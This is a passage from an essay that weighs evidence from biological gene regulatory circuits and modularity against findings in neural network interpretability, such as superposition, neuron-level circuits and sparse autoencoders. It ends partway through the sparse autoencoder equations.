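The excess is much less surprising under the stricter comparison, but the real network still has six times as many feed-forward loops as expected. The chapter also reports that yeast and a second bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, have nearly the same excesses and shortages of three-gene patterns as *E. coli*. This similarity is some of the best evidence for Alon's claim that evolution repeatedly produces the same circuit elements.

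### A circuit that ignores short signals

A common pattern is not yet an explained one. Alon's account of the feed-forward loop goes further and gives it a job. Suppose that X and Y are both activators and that the cell makes Z only when both are present, an AND gate. A signal switches X on at once, but Y has to build up from nothing. Its amount after time *t* is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*ₛ(1 − e^(−*at*))

where *Y*ₛ is the level at which Y settles, and *a* is the rate at which the cell loses Y through breakdown and dilution. If Z needs an amount *K* of Y, setting *Y*(*t*) equal to *K* gives the time before Z can start:

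delay = (1/*a*) ln[1/(1 − *K*/*Y*ₛ)]

When *K* is half of *Y*ₛ, the delay is (ln 2)/*a*, which is the half-life of Y. If that half-life is 20 minutes, a signal shorter than 20 minutes never starts production of Z. After a 15-minute signal, for instance, Y has reached only 41% of its settled level. Raising *K* to 90% of *Y*ₛ would lengthen the delay to about 66 minutes, and lowering *K* to 10% would shorten the delay to 3 minutes.

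When the signal ends, X immediately becomes inactive and the AND gate stops production of Z. Because only the start is delayed, the circuit keeps the cell from making proteins in response to a brief fluctuation.

Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003), in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element in transcription*, tested this in living *E. coli*, where the genes for digesting the sugar arabinose form such a loop. They suddenly changed the level of cAMP, a small molecule that signals a shortage of glucose, and tracked the genes' response with a fluorescent protein. The response had the predicted asymmetry while the loop was still connected to the rest of the cell, so the loop's function didn't depend on isolating it.

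### The sea urchin embryo

Eric Davidson's group at Caltech explained a gene network much larger than a three-gene loop. It forms the gut, the skeleton and related tissues of a sea urchin embryo. *Self-Organization and Genomic Causality in Models of Morphogenesis* describes the group's work as the most successful causal model of a complex organism's early development.

In *How Does the Regulatory Genome Work?*, Istrail and Peter recount how the group did it. About 50 transcription factors and signalling molecules take part during the first 30 hours. The researchers disrupted each one in turn and measured the effect on all the others. They also studied the stretches of DNA where the factors bind, which helps distinguish direct links from indirect ones.

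One circuit in this network acts as a memory. A signal from neighbouring cells switches on a gene called *gcm*, which activates *gatae*, which activates *six1/2*. The products of *six1/2* and *gcm* together then keep *gcm* on. Istrail and Peter illustrate the effect with an example in which each step takes one hour. All three genes stay on after a four-hour signal, because the loop is complete before the signal ends, but they soon switch off after a one-hour signal.

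*Predictive computation of genomic logic processing functions in embryonic development* (Peter, Faure and Davidson, 2012) turned the whole network into a Boolean model, in which every gene is either on or off. Each gene has a logical rule, such as "on if B and C were on three hours ago and D was off". The model starts with the factors already present in the egg and computes the state of every gene, hour by hour, in four regions of the embryo.

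*Encoded Network Logic for Embryonic Development* (Davidson, 2013) reported that between 18 and 30 hours the model was right for 130 of 132 combinations of gene and region. Hourly comparisons at 2,772 points in space and time found very few significant discrepancies. These scores probably overstate the model's accuracy a little, since correctly predicting that a gene stays off in a region would count as a success.

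The timing is more convincing. The model used a three-hour delay for almost every link. Davidson and a colleague had calculated that delay in 2003 from measured rates of making mRNA and protein, so the researchers had not chosen it to make the model fit. Changing it to four hours made the model fit badly, whereas many wrong models would presumably have fit about as well after such a change.

They also simulated interventions. The Node's *The in silico metamorphosis of the best known metazoan GRN* (2012) describes one in which they removed a signalling gene called *delta* from the cells that build the skeleton. Genes switched off or became active in the wrong place, just as they do in real embryos. But the researchers had built the network from experiments of this kind, so the match was unsurprising.

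For a harder test, the researchers simulated a 1935 experiment in which Sven Hörstadius moved the future skeleton-building cells to the opposite end of an embryo, where a second gut then grew. They gave cells at that end of the model embryo the starting factors of skeleton-building cells, and the surrounding cells formed three rings with the correct patterns of gene activity. The model had enough information to reproduce the effects of rearranging the embryo as well as disabling its genes.

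Biologists have also explained a gene circuit in the sea squirt, as they have in the sea urchin. *A digital twin reproducing gene regulatory network dynamics of early Ciona embryos* concerns a sea squirt in which 13 regulatory genes switch on at the 32-cell stage. Biologists have written logical rules that predict where 12 of them switch on.

### From cells to neural networks

Wentworth begins *Book Review* with a talk by a biologist who had evolved an electronic circuit on a computer and asked an engineer to analyse it. The engineer refused, "because it was not designed to be understandable by humans". The biologist thought the same was true of organisms, a view Wentworth once shared but no longer holds.

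The first part of his inference from Alon's circuits to neural networks is that a system can be comprehensible even if nobody designed it. The circuits above are examples, so a lack of design is not enough to make a cell or a neural network incomprehensible. Neural networks could still be incomprehensible for another reason, such as their size.

The need to work reliably limits a system to a few designs, which people can then learn. Wentworth cites a computer search for chemical systems that could lay out a body pattern even when the amounts of their ingredients varied. Only systems in a few tiny regions of the search space worked, and they all used a similar mechanism.

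This part is harder to apply to trained networks. Much of the reliability in Alon's examples protects against molecular noise. One cell may have 20% more receptors than another, and designs that don't work under that variation disappear. A trained network's arithmetic is almost exactly repeatable, so it doesn't face this pressure. It does have to handle inputs that were not in its training data, which might also rule out most designs. Evidence for that has to come from trained networks rather than biology, and it includes the circuits researchers have found repeatedly in language models.

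### Are the explained circuits typical?

Textbooks contain the circuits that biologists have understood, so Alon's may make the rest of the cell seem easier to understand than it is. The map of *E. coli*'s gene network may have a similar bias. Biologists find it harder to detect a regulator that acts only in combination with others, as the fan-in errors in DREAM3 showed, so the known network is probably simpler than the real one.

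Research on bacterial swimming shows the bias. Matthiessen chose *E. coli* as a case study partly because its circuit has few components. *Bacillus subtilis* also adapts precisely, but it uses three adaptation systems where *E. coli* uses one, and removing any two of them severely impairs its movement. The biologists who studied it did not know why it needs three. Another bacterium has an estimated three separate chemical-sensing pathways, which also interact. The principles learned from *E. coli* help biologists understand these relatives, but *E. coli*, the standard example, has the simplest circuit of the group.

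Defenders of the optimistic argument can answer that some circuits will remain unexplained until biology is finished, so an unexplained circuit may still be comprehensible. Some mechanisms that look messy or wasteful have turned out to have a purpose. For example, when a ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, binds a molecule, it consumes energy and waits before using the molecule. The wait reduces errors because wrong molecules fall off sooner than right ones.

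That answer is fair, but it leaves open how much of a cell biologists will eventually explain. The sea urchin network is better evidence because Davidson's group chose a stage of development and tried to include every regulator involved in it, rather than picking out a tidy circuit. Some selection remains, since they were working on an embryo that is unusually convenient to study.

### Would unselected networks have the same motifs?

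Alon's counts support the optimistic argument only if the random networks are a fair comparison. In 2004 Artzy-Randrup and colleagues argued that they were not. According to the summary in *Network motifs* (Ingram, Stumpf and Stark, 2006), they objected that the random networks ignored physical distance. Suppose components connect mostly to their neighbours. If X connects to Y and Y connects to Z, then X and Z are probably close together too, so a link from X to Z is likely. Feed-forward loops would then be common even if they did nothing useful. When researchers allowed for distance, the most over-represented pattern in both *E. coli* and yeast was a different one, the bi-fan, in which two regulators each control the same two genes.

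Camas and Poyatos (2008), in *What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?*, add that transcription factors with very many targets will often regulate the same genes even without selection for shared targets. This overlap alone would produce many feed-forward loops and bi-fans.

One reply is that some types of feed-forward loop are much more common than others. Each of the loop's three links can activate or repress, which gives eight types, and two of these make up about 84% of the loops in *E. coli*. *Dynamic Properties of Network Motifs Contribute to Biological Network Organization* treats this as further evidence that the loop has a particular role. But as Wentworth notes, a transcription factor rarely activates some genes and represses others. If no factor ever did both, only four of the eight types could exist, and those four account for 98% of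 the loops in *E. coli*. Of these four, the two common types are the ones in which X, the factor at the top of the loop, is an activator. The pattern may therefore mean only that X is usually an activator.

A biologist trying to understand a cell may not need to know why a pattern is common. Green and colleagues point out that a search for frequent patterns can usefully guide research even if the random comparison is unsound, provided that researchers follow it up with other methods. The pattern's origin matters much more for Wentworth's inference. Other optimised systems might contain similarly functional patterns if selection favoured feed-forward loops for what they do, but there is much less reason to expect this if the loops are by-products of how genes happen to connect. Motif counts therefore support optimism about neural networks less strongly than the arabinose experiment, which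 tested a function directly.

### The same wiring can do different jobs

Ingram and colleagues raised a second problem, about function. They concluded that the bi-fan has no characteristic behaviour. They modelled it with about 30 differential equations and compared five versions, based on examples reported in yeast, using the same reaction rates and exposing each version to steady signals and to pulses. In one version, each input passed through to an output. Two others had identical links, all of them activating, but one needed both regulators to switch a gene on (an AND gate) and the other needed only one (an OR gate).

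The feed-forward loop has the same weakness. If an OR gate replaces its AND gate, Z starts as soon as the signal arrives but continues for a while after the signal stops, so the circuit tolerates brief interruptions instead of ignoring brief signals. A wiring diagram would look the same for both versions, even with a sign on every link.

*Form and function in gene regulatory networks* (Ahnert and Fink, 2016) argues that wiring does determine something about function, if function means more than a particular pattern of gene activity. Ahnert and Fink examined all 104 distinct ways of wiring three genes in a model where each gene is either on or off. Such a circuit eventually settles into a fixed state or a repeating cycle, and they found that the wiring strongly affects which cycle lengths are possible and how many starting states lead to each outcome. Memory is a simple example of wiring's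 effect. The sea urchin's feedback loop can keep its genes on after a signal has gone, but a feed-forward loop cannot do so indefinitely, whatever its gates.

A circuit's wiring therefore rules out some functions but doesn't determine which one it performs. Ingram and colleagues wrote that to narrow the possibilities further, biologists would need reaction rates or measurements over time, which were difficult to obtain on a large scale. This is a much smaller obstacle for interpretability researchers, who already have the equivalent information about a trained network. But in both fields, the limits of wiring are a reason not to expect much from counts of wiring patterns alone.

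### What the explained circuits have in common

In each of these cases, biologists began with a definite behaviour and already knew many of the parts, advantages the DREAM teams lacked. They then changed individual parts, measured the effects on the others, and wrote an equation or logical rule for how the inputs to each gene or protein combine. Researchers can do all of this with a trained network, but they have to find suitable parts first.

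The circuits also tolerate imprecision. In the sea urchin, each gene switches on well before its regulators reach their final levels. Davidson concluded that exact levels matter little, so a model that treats each gene as "on" or "off" could work. In *E. coli*, adaptation still works after large changes in the amounts of the proteins involved. Biologists could therefore explain these behaviours without measuring every quantity. A language model's output may depend on small differences between many contributions, in which case researchers could not explain it without measuring them all.

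The explained circuits are also small, ranging from three genes to about 50 regulators, and the largest took many years of experiments. *Developmental gene regulatory networks in sea urchins and what we can learn* (Martik, Lyons and McClay, 2016) reports that the embryo has at least 15 cell types by the time the sea urchin model ends. In 2012 Caltech reported that Davidson considered a complete model of the embryo's development "just a matter of time, effort, and resources". EchinoWiki's *Davidson Lab Gene Regulatory Networks* dates the network's last update to 2014. Davidson died in 2015, so the end of the updates doesn't show that the method had reached its limit, but nobody has yet shown that it extends to the whole animal.

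Extending it would be easier if biologists could explain one circuit at a time and then join the results. This is only partly possible in the sea urchin network. Peter and Davidson (2017), in *Assessing regulatory information in developmental gene regulatory networks*, found that its smaller circuits are interconnected and that the same gene can belong to several of them.

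## Whether cells are made of modules

Overlap between circuits, as in the sea urchin network, makes a whole system much harder to explain. Suppose a system has 50 parts, and an experimenter can leave each one working or disable it. Testing every combination would take 2^50 experiments, about a million billion. If the parts fall into five groups of ten that don't affect one another, testing every combination within each group takes 5 × 2^10, or 5,120, experiments. No biologist tests every combination, but the number of possible interactions to rule out shrinks in the same way.

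In *From molecular to modular cell biology*, Hartwell, Hopfield and colleagues (1999) argued that cells are made of modules, which they defined as discrete entities whose functions are separable from those of other modules. The separation can be physical, as in the ribosome, which gathers the reactions for building a protein into one particle. It can also be chemical, as with the proteins that steer a swimming bacterium, which mix with thousands of others but react only with particular partners.

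A module lets scientists leave out detail. In 1952 Hodgkin and Huxley published equations for the electrical impulse in a nerve cell, and correctly described how its speed depends on the width of the nerve fibre, before anyone knew anything about the proteins that carry the current.

Hartwell and colleagues thought it unlikely that biologists could deduce a module's circuitry from genome-wide data on gene expression and protein binding alone. The DREAM5 results later supported this view for expression data. Hartwell and colleagues also acknowledged that biologists had analysed very few modules in detail, and that one component may belong to different modules at different times.

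### Three meanings of "module"

A module of wiring is a group of components with many links to one another and few to the rest of the network. Researchers can look for such groups on a map of the network, and they often score the result with a quantity called *Q*. For a network whose links have no direction,

*Q* = Σ [*ℓ*/*L* − (*d*/2*L*)²]

where *L* is the number of links in the network, *ℓ* is the number inside one module, and *d* is the number of link ends attached to that module's components. The sum runs over all the modules. The squared term is the share of links that would fall inside the module by chance. Two triangles joined by a single link have *L* = 7, and each triangle has *ℓ* = 3 and *d* = 7, so *Q* is 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Treating all six components as one module gives a *Q* of 0.

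A functional module still performs its function when a biologist isolates it or moves it somewhere else. A dynamical module is a group of components with a distinct pattern of activity over time, such as oscillating or flipping between two states. Dynamical modules can share components.

Biologists often look for modules in a network's wiring, hoping that these will also be functional modules. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* gives a reason to expect this: when few links leave a group, a disturbance inside it often stays there. But Verd, Monk and Jaeger (2019), in *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network*, argue that wiring and function are only loosely connected, because the same wiring, such as the bi-fan, can do different jobs.

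### Parts that work after a move

The most direct evidence for functional modules comes from taking them out of the cell. Hartwell and colleagues cite experiments in which biologists put the ion channels and pumps of nerve and muscle cells into cells that don't normally produce electrical impulses, which then began to produce them. Biologists have also made proteins, copied DNA and broken down sugar in a test tube, using the relevant molecules without the rest of the cell.

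Another example is the virus lambda, which can either destroy the bacterium it infects or lie dormant in its DNA. A small circuit of regulatory proteins determines which happens. Researchers worked out the circuit by studying mutant viruses, then rebuilt it in engineered bacteria and confirmed key predictions about it.

These experiments avoid a weakness of motif counts, which depend on a comparison with random networks. But they have their own bias, because biologists hear about the transplants that worked. Hartwell and colleagues say other modules are harder to rebuild from purified components. They also warn that a part that seems unnecessary in the laboratory may matter for accuracy or in rare harsh conditions, so a transplant that appears to work may have left something out.

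When a part does pass the test, biologists have much less to work out. A biologist who understands the ribosome doesn't need a new explanation of protein synthesis for every gene.

### Why evolution might produce modules

Selection for a single task doesn't reliably produce modules. Simulated evolution towards a fixed goal usually produces a system whose parts are heavily interconnected, much like the circuit that Thompson evolved to tell two tones apart.

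In 2005 Kashtan and Alon got a different result by changing the goal every 20 generations. Each new goal combined the same smaller problems in a new way. For example, a network might first have to report whether an object appears on both sides of an image, and later whether one appears on either side. Checking each side separately is useful for both tasks. The networks evolved modules that matched the smaller problems. They also reached good performance faster than networks with a fixed goal.

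Kashtan and Alon suggest that changing goals push the population towards networks that need only a few changes to reach a good solution to each goal. A modular network needs few changes because mutations can alter how the outputs of the two detectors combine while leaving the detectors intact.

It is less clear how often goals change in this way in nature. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) note in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* that bacteria from more changeable environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks, which fits the theory. But they doubt that enough environments change piece by piece, and quickly enough, to explain all the modularity in biology.

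Their own explanation is that modularity would be a by-product of selection for fewer and shorter connections, because a nerve fibre takes material to build and energy to run. They tested this on networks with eight inputs, arranged as the left and right halves of a tiny eye. The goal, which never changed, was to detect whether both halves contained an object. Selection favoured correct answers in all 100 runs, and in half of them it also favoured fewer and shorter connections, though less strongly. The table compares the two sets of runs, beginning with the networks after 25,000 generations. The last two rows come from further runs that moved successful networks to a new goal.

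| Result | Correct answers only | Correct answers and low cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of patterns answered correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

Combining connection costs with changing goals raised modularity further, so the two explanations are compatible. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) that connection costs also led networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy. Without the costs, no hierarchy evolved, even when the task was hierarchical. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, by Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, examines whether modularity can also come from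 the way mutations alter interactions.

Two further results from Clune and colleagues weaken the case for inferring modules from success at a task, or understanding from modules. They found networks with perfect scores at both high and low levels of modularity, so the task did not require modules. When they set a task that needed all the inputs at once and had no separate halves, connection costs still raised *Q*, though not as far. A high *Q* can therefore result from keeping connection costs low, even when there are no separate jobs for the modules to do.

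The case for connection costs is also weaker for genes than for nerves. Clune and colleagues suggest possible costs, such as the limited room for transcription factors on the DNA beside a gene, but leave it to future work to show that these costs shape gene networks.

### When connecting a part changes it

In a cell, a copy of a transcription factor that is attached to one gene is unavailable to the others, so a gene affects the supply of the factor that regulates it. A wiring diagram leaves this out because each arrow shows influence running only one way. Del Vecchio, Ninfa and Sontag (2008), in *Modular cell biology*, call this back-effect retroactivity and compare it to a water tank whose outlet pressure changes when somebody connects a second tank.

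Their simplest example is a protein X that the cell neither makes nor breaks down. The number of free copies is

*X* = *X*ₜₒₜₐₗ / (1 + *p*/*k*)

where *p* is the number of unoccupied binding sites, and *k* is the number of free copies at which half the sites would be occupied. Suppose there are 100 copies of X and *k* is 10. If a biologist adds 60 binding sites, 50 of them fill up and 10 stay empty, leaving 100/(1 + 10/10) = 50 free copies. Every other gene that responds to X now has half as much of it to respond to, although the diagram has no arrow from the new sites to those genes.

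Most cells keep making and losing their transcription factors. If production is steady, the number of free copies eventually returns to its old level, and the new sites only slow the changes along the way. Binding is usually much faster than production, and in that case the protein changes at 1 − *R* times its original speed, where

*R* = 1 / [1 + (1 + *X*/*k*)² / (*P*/*k*)]

and *P* is the total number of sites. With *k* = 10, *P* = 40 and 10 free copies of X, *R* is 0.5, so X responds half as fast. With 90 free copies, *R* is only about 0.04. Retroactivity is therefore a problem mainly when a transcription factor is scarce compared with its binding sites, or binds to them tightly.

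A delay can ruin a circuit. Del Vecchio and colleagues simulated a protein whose production rose and fell regularly, then connected it to a large number of binding sites. At the protein's average level, their figures give an *R* of about 0.96, so its concentration could change at only a twenty-fifth of its former speed. As a result, its oscillations became smaller and lagged behind. A biologist who understood the circuit perfectly in isolation would have been wrong about how it behaved when connected to the binding sites.

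Retroactivity is only one way a module's surroundings alter it. *Modular Composition of Gene Transcription Networks* also lists competition for the cell's shared resources, effects on growth, and undiscovered regulatory links.

Engineers protect circuits from this kind of load with an amplifier and strong negative feedback. If the circuit amplifies its input *u* by a factor *G*, feeds back a fraction *K* of its output, and suffers a disturbance *s*, its output is

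*y* = (*Gu* + *s*) / (1 + *KG*)

With *K* = 1 and *G* = 99, the output is 99% of the input plus 1% of the disturbance. Del Vecchio and colleagues calculated that cells could get a similar effect from a pair of enzymes that rapidly add phosphate groups to a protein and remove them. Such cycles are common in signalling, so evolution may already have insulated some parts of the cell. *Modularity in Signaling Systems* reports, from experiments in test tubes and living cells, that signalling modules are generally not insulated but can be tuned so that they are.

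Retroactivity adds work at every connection for someone explaining a cell part by part, but it doesn't force them to study the whole cell at once. The formula for *R* uses only quantities at the connection itself and stays the same however large the network is. But those quantities are binding strengths and protein amounts, and Lazebnik complained that biologists' arrows leave them out. Trained neural networks avoid the problem because any number of later units can read a neuron's activation without using it up.

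### Distinct behaviours from shared genes

Different definitions of a module give different answers for the gap genes of the fruit fly. Four of these genes, *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* and *giant*, help divide the middle of the embryo into segments. They switch on in broad, overlapping bands in response to proteins whose levels vary from head to tail, and they repress one another. The genes are so few and so densely linked that no group stands apart from the rest, so a search for modules in the wiring finds none.

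Verd and colleagues looked for modules of dynamics instead. They started with equations that earlier work had fitted to measured protein levels. They removed one gene at a time from the model at the start of the last stage before the embryo changes shape, then checked where along the embryo's length the other genes still behaved correctly. In each region, one of the four genes was unnecessary.

| Distance from the head end | Unnecessary gene | Behaviour of the other three |
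|---|---|---|
| 35–47% | *knirps* | Edges of the bands stay in place |
| 49–59% | *giant* | Edges stay in place up to about 52%, and move beyond it |
| 61–75% | *hunchback* | Edges move towards the head |

The three remaining circuits overlap, and all of them include *Krüppel*. They also have the same wiring, but they behave differently because their links differ in strength and the signals from the egg vary along the embryo.

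This separation also affects how flies evolve. In the scuttle fly, a related species, the boundary between fixed and moving edges lies at about 40% instead of 52%, but the basic order of the bands is the same. In the model, the middle circuit is close to a tipping point, so strengthening *Krüppel*'s repression of *hunchback* shifts the boundary towards the head. Moving it as far as in the scuttle fly takes at least one more change. The gap gene network seems to let one trait evolve without disturbing the rest, even though it lacks the separate wiring that biologists often argue this requires.

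Verd and colleagues doubt that the gap genes are unusual. They describe a computer search by other researchers for networks that could produce two different behaviours. Some of these networks had a separate circuit for each behaviour, some used exactly the same genes and links for both, and most were in between.

The evidence for the three circuits comes from a model, and past 63% the third circuit stops reproducing the full model's behaviour. Dynamical modules also save less work than modules of wiring do. Verd and colleagues could divide the system only because they already had accurate equations for all of it, so the modules made the full model easier to understand but not easier to build. They name the small number of systems with such equations as the main limit on their approach.

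### Traits that involve nearly every gene

Evidence also comes from human genetics. Geneticists compare the DNA of many thousands of people to find variants (places where people's DNA differs) that correlate with a trait such as height. If a trait depended on one module, these variants should cluster around that module's genes.

Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017), in *An expanded view of complex traits*, found very little clustering. The 697 places in the genome firmly linked to height explained only 16% of its variation. They estimated that 62% of all common variants are associated with some difference in height. Most of these are merely inherited alongside a nearby variant that affects height, but more than 100,000 have effects of their own. The typical common variant is associated with a difference of about 0.14 mm.

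To explain this pattern, Boyle and colleagues proposed the omnigenic model, in which a modest number of core genes affect a trait directly. Regulatory networks are so interconnected that nearly every other gene active in the relevant cells is only a few steps from a core gene, and therefore has a small influence on the trait. These peripheral genes may outnumber the core genes by 100 to 1. If each contributed a twentieth as much variation as a core gene, together they would contribute five times as much as all the core genes combined.

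Some of the evidence fits the model well. Variants in DNA that is inactive in the relevant tissue contribute little or nothing to a trait. For schizophrenia, genes active in many tissues contribute more in total than genes specific to the brain, because there are more of them. These results show that the causes of a trait are widely scattered, but the idea that an interconnected network explains this is still a hypothesis.

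Another possibility is that a trait such as diabetes depends on several separate processes, each with its own genes. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* argues that this can't be the full explanation, because even the level of a single substance in the blood, urate, can depend on a huge number of variants. The study also found recognisable core pathways among these scattered variants, as the omnigenic model predicts.

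In *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied by the Core Gene Omnigenic Model*, Wray, Wijmenga and colleagues (2018) accept that the causes are scattered but doubt that core genes are few. They point out that most apparently healthy people carry about 100 mutations that disable a gene, which suggests that cells have many back-up mechanisms. A disease could have so many core genes that the distinction between core and peripheral stops being useful. They also consider the word "omnigenic" unnecessary, since geneticists have long used an "infinitesimal" model in which every gene contributes.

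They also object that a variant's effect may be small because it changes a gene's activity only slightly, even if the gene itself is important. Many approved drugs act on the products of genes whose common variants have only weak effects. So small effects scattered across many genes are poor evidence that most of those genes are marginal.

Which side is right greatly affects how much an explanation of a trait must include. Boyle and colleagues suggest that core genes might be defined as those whose variants and activity, once known, leave the peripheral genes with no further information to add about the trait. Such a set would be well worth finding, because an explanation could stop there. If Wray and colleagues are right, there may be no small set at which to stop. As of 2025, Ratajczak, Heinig and Falter-Braun, in *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits*, still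 described the core genes, and the paths leading to them, as unknown for most traits.

### Nearly separable systems

In 1962 the social scientist Herbert Simon described a middle position, which he called near-decomposability. In such a system, the parts of a module affect one another strongly, while modules affect one another weakly but not negligibly. Each module behaves almost independently over short periods, and over long periods it responds only to the overall state of the others.

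Simon's example was heat in a building. Suppose that a thick wall separates two rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. A temperature difference between neighbouring cubicles halves every minute, and a difference between the rooms halves every 100 minutes. After ten minutes, the difference between the cubicles has fallen to a thousandth of what it was, while the difference between the rooms is still at 93%. Somebody studying one room for ten minutes can therefore ignore the other, but over a day they would need the other room's average temperature, though not the temperature of each cubicle.

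Much of the evidence about cells fits this picture. Friedlander and colleagues define modularity as near-decomposability, and *Retroactivity in the Context of Modularly Structured Biomolecular Systems* calls biological systems "quasi-modular" because they are neither independent enough to be modular nor fully interconnected. Boyle and colleagues' omnigenic model is also compatible with it, since the kind of network they have in mind contains distinct modules joined by frequent long-range links. Pritchard, who helped develop that model, later worked on *Gene regulatory network structure informs the distribution of perturbation effects* (Aguirre, Spence and colleagues, 2025), which lists modular organisation among the key properties of gene networks.

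The gap genes fit less well. Their circuits share components, so there is no weak boundary at which to cut.

Recent work on blood traits shows what an explanation of a nearly decomposable system might look like. In *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*, Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025) set out to trace how genes affect traits through an intermediate level of cellular functions, which they call programs. According to Gladstone Institutes' *Genomic Maps Untangle the Complex Roots of Disease*, they combined genetic data with an earlier experiment in which a researcher had disabled every gene in a line of leukaemia cells, one at a time. One gene they studied, *SUPT5H*, is linked to an inherited blood disorder. Tech Explorist's *New study bridges the gap between genes and disease risk* reports that it affects haemoglobin through three programs: it promotes haemoglobin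 production, and it slows both cell division and the recycling of the cell's own components. Three programs are far easier to follow than thousands of genes, but a biologist who studied only one program would have underestimated what the gene does.

When a system is nearly decomposable, studying its groups of parts separately still avoids most of the tests. If the five groups of ten parts affect one another only by being on or off as a whole, an experimenter needs 32 further tests to cover every combination of groups, for a total of 5,152. Whether weak influences can be ignored depends on what the explanation is for. Ignoring thousands of them may be fine when explaining how bones grow, but together they account for most of the inherited difference in height between two people, so an explanation of that difference has to include them.

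## Whether trained networks have natural parts

The first premise of the pessimistic argument is that blind optimisation shaped both cells and trained networks, without favouring designs that people can understand. Cells turned out to be partly modular anyway, but trained networks might be less so because training puts them under different pressures. Researchers can study those pressures directly. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) states that "nothing about the learning process is hidden", since anyone training a network knows the rule that updates its weights and can record every weight at every step, whereas evolution left no such record of how a cell's network formed.

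### Evolution and gradient descent compared

Molecular noise rules out many designs in cells. Trained networks don't face this noise, so a solution that depends on a delicate balance among hundreds of weights can persist.

Trained networks also face less pressure to limit their connections. Clune and colleagues' simulated networks became modular when selection favoured fewer and shorter connections, but an ordinary transformer multiplies by every weight whatever its value, so setting one to zero doesn't reduce the computation. Many training runs do include weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but it usually depends on the square of each weight, which favours several weak connections over one strong one. For example, replacing one connection of weight 1 with four of weight 0.25 that all carry the same signal keeps the combined effect the same but reduces the penalty from 1 to 4 × 0.25²,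 or 0.25.

Kashtan and Alon's networks evolved modules because the goal kept switching between combinations of the same smaller problems, and modules helped the networks adapt quickly to each switch. The text used to train a language model also contains many tasks that share smaller problems, such as closing a bracket in code and in prose. But the language model doesn't have to adapt quickly from one goal to the next, because each step of gradient descent usually averages over a mixture of examples.

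Evolution can duplicate a gene, and the two copies can then specialise. Gradient descent has no step that copies a working part, although engineers build in some copying by applying the same weights at every token position. Both evolution and gradient descent can make one part serve several purposes. Genes in the sea urchin network belong to more than one circuit, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) notes that a single weight can contribute differently to many circuits.

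Noise, penalties on connections and changing goals therefore put less pressure to separate into parts on a network in ordinary training than on an evolving cell. This comparison only suggests what to expect, and researchers still have to look inside the networks to see whether they have natural parts.

### Why single neurons are poor units

Biologists start with a list of parts, the genes. Neurons are the obvious counterpart in a trained network, but many of them respond to several unrelated things.

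*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation. A layer with *n* neurons outputs *n* numbers, which define a point in *n*-dimensional space, and a feature corresponds to a direction in that space. Only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but a network can store more than *n* features if it lets their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

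Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, using directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are active, the network stores the sum of their directions. To read a feature, a later neuron multiplies each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces any negative total with zero.

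| Active features | Stored numbers | Totals for A, B, C | Final readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are perfect when one feature is active, too weak when two are active, and useless when all three are. If each feature is independently active in 1% of inputs, two or more are active together in only about 0.03% of them, so the network gains a third feature with almost no loss of accuracy. Such overlaps rise to half of all inputs if each feature is active half the time.

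The example also shows the problem with studying one neuron at a time. The first stored number is −0.5 for both B and C, and the second is zero for A but nonzero for B and C. Neither number represents a single feature, although the network can distinguish all three.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that changing the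 weight decay changes the amount of superposition in a toy model.

Neurons may be better units than this suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how the model Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". About 200 MLP neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly with the other neurons fixed at their average activity. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse, partly because they used each MLP layer's output, where the neurons' activations have already been mixed together. Circuits made of those outputs were about 100 times larger.

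This is good evidence that we can locate a computation by looking at neurons, but weaker evidence that each neuron is a part with one job, since a neuron in this circuit may do something unrelated in other sentences.

### Looking for features with a sparse autoencoder

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them. They most often use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network trained on the activations of the model they are studying. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists its use on a one-layer transformer in 2023 and on the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

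Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard equations. Let **h** be the list of activations at one point in the model. An encoder turns it into a longer list **z**, with one number for each candidate feature:

**z** = *σ*(**W**ₑ**h** + **b**ₑ)

Here **W**ₑ and **b**ₑ are the encoder's weights and offsets, and *σ* is a function that leaves most of the numbers at zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations:

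**ĥ** = **W**_d**z** + **b**_d

Each column of **W**_d is the direction of one feature, so the decoder adds up the directions of the active features. Gradient descent adjusts both sets of weights to reduce the loss

*L* = ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + *αR*(**z**)

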